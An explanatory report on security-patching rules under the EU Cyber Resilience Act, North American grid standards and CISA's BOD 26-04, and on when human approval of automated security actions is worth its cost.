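The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, whose main requirements are due to apply from December 2027, pushes consumer products towards automatic updates. "Where applicable", products must install security updates automatically by default, with an easy way to opt out and an option to postpone, according to the text in Danish Standards' *Essential cybersecurity requirements and definitions*.

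The Act's preamble exempts products whose users wouldn't reasonably expect automatic updates, including products for professional networks, especially in critical and industrial settings where an update could interfere with operations. Their makers must still tell users about flaws and supply patches without delay, but the owner decides when to install them. The preamble guides how courts read the law but isn't binding by itself, so the exemption depends on the words "where applicable" in the binding text.

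Under another part of the preamble, makers should separate security updates from new features where they can. This should reduce the need for approval, because a patch without new features changes less of the software and is less likely to break it.

The North American electricity grid has a stricter rule that encourages review. At least every 35 days, a power company must evaluate which new security patches apply to its equipment. Within another 35 days, it must install each applicable patch or write a dated mitigation plan, according to *Security Patch Management* (2026) by Texas RE, which oversees the rule in Texas. A patch released just after one evaluation can therefore wait about 70 days before the company must install it or write a plan, and a plan can delay installation further. A senior manager must approve any extension of the plan.

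The standard doesn't forbid automatic installation, but the company has to evaluate each patch first and keep evidence that it did. A writer on Energy Central, an industry website, calls the rule hugely expensive for the security it provides, because it treats patches for harmless and dangerous flaws the same way. That criticism seems fair, because documenting patches for harmless flaws takes time away from testing patches for dangerous ones. The rule also misses flaws that have no patch, which ReliabilityFirst's *Patch Management Mitigation Plans* (2023) advises companies to look for.

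In March 2026 the US energy regulator, FERC, approved updated grid security standards, mainly to accommodate newer technology such as virtual machines. Several provisions let a company claim an exception if its system can't meet a requirement. FERC (2026) ordered clear criteria for when companies may claim an exception and what they must do instead.

US government agencies now have much shorter deadlines for fixing security flaws. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a directive from the federal cybersecurity agency, sets each deadline according to whether outsiders can reach the machine, whether attackers are known to be exploiting the flaw, whether they can automate the whole attack, and whether it gives them total control. The table is based on the summary in Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026).

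| Deadline | Example |
|---|---|
| 3 days, plus a check for signs of a break-in | A flaw that attackers are known to exploit and that gives total control |
| 3 days | An exposed machine with a flaw that allows an automated attack and total control, but no known exploitation |
| 14 days | Most other flaws known to be exploited |
| 60 days | A machine outsiders can't reach, with a flaw that allows an automated attack but only partial control |
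| Next major upgrade | "No" to all four questions |

The agency gives attackers' use of AI as one reason for the change. In October it told federal agencies to deal with the exploited PHP flaws within eight days of the patches coming out (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*).

A committee that meets weekly could easily miss a three-day deadline. But *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise* (Satter, 2026) reports that agencies may disable the software or take it off the internet instead of patching it within that time. The directive also reduces the amount of urgent work. At one large agency, only 1 percent of the cases fell under the three-day deadlines, and more than 60 percent could wait for the next upgrade. Staff could review that 1 percent properly if software sorted the rest.

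Agencies also have a reason to keep a person involved when patching under the strictest deadline. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* summarises the accompanying guidance, which recommends saving evidence from a machine's memory before patching it. An automatic update that restarts the server would erase that evidence, and the agency might never learn that an attacker had been there. Software could copy the memory first, but people would still have to investigate the contents.

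The directive binds only civilian federal agencies, though the agency has "strongly encouraged" operators of critical infrastructure to follow it, according to AFCEA, a professional association. An American power company may therefore be legally required to act within about 70 days but officially encouraged to act within three.

### How many organisations let software act alone?

Reliable independent figures are scarce. Qualys's figure of 27 percent for autonomous patching is a share of patches rather than organisations, and many of Microsoft's customers may have its automatic defences only because they are turned on by default.

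According to Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, quoted by Tenable, organisations fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws on the government's list of exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before. The median time to fix a flaw completely was 43 days. This is indirect evidence that most organisations don't patch everything automatically, since automatic patching should fix more flaws sooner. But the delay may have little to do with approval, because companies lose track of some servers and some old equipment has no patch.

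In *Manual Patching Can’t Outrun AI. Automated Remediation Can*, written for Qualys, Patel argues that patching by hand can't keep up. But Patel recommends fully automatic updates mainly for browsers and other standalone programs, where a bad update is unlikely to stop the business, and says customers should test any patch Qualys rates as unreliable before deploying it widely. This caution is more informative because it goes against the vendor's interest.

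A good survey would ask separately about laptops, servers, administrators' accounts and industrial controllers, because one company may give a different answer for each. It would also check the settings, because an IT manager who doesn't know that a vendor has changed a default will give the wrong answer.

### Does approval catch mistakes?

Approval helps only if the person refuses wrong actions and lets right ones through quickly. Suppose an analyst reviews all 1,000 laptop isolations that a security tool proposes in a year, and 99 percent of them are correct. The analyst spends three minutes on each and catches five of the ten mistakes. If each mistake would have kept someone from working for three hours, the analyst has spent 50 hours to save 15 hours of work.

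The analyst will also refuse some correct requests. If the analyst refuses 1 percent of them, about ten real attacks continue. The company would do better without this approval step, even before counting the delay to the other 980 correct requests.

People review approval requests less well when there are more of them. An analyst with 200 requests in an eight-hour shift has less than two and a half minutes for each, and after approving the first 150 without finding a mistake, will probably look less carefully at the next 50. At that point, the approval step still delays each action but adds little checking.

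The result is different for the most powerful accounts. There may be only 20 requests a year to disable an administrator's account, and wrongly disabling one during an outage could waste thousands of hours of work. An analyst has time to spend half an hour on each request, but an attacker with that account can do enormous damage in that time. A company can reduce this risk by having software block new sessions immediately, which is easy to undo, while a person decides whether to disable the account.

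Having time doesn't guarantee a good decision either. The staff who overrode Gandalf, Azure's update monitor, had its evidence but trusted their own experience instead.

An approver is most useful when they have information that the software lacks. For example, a nurse knows that a pump is connected to a patient, and a plant engineer knows that a chemical batch will be ruined if the controller restarts before noon. Sending the request to an analyst in another city who sees only the alert that the software has already processed delays the response without adding any information.
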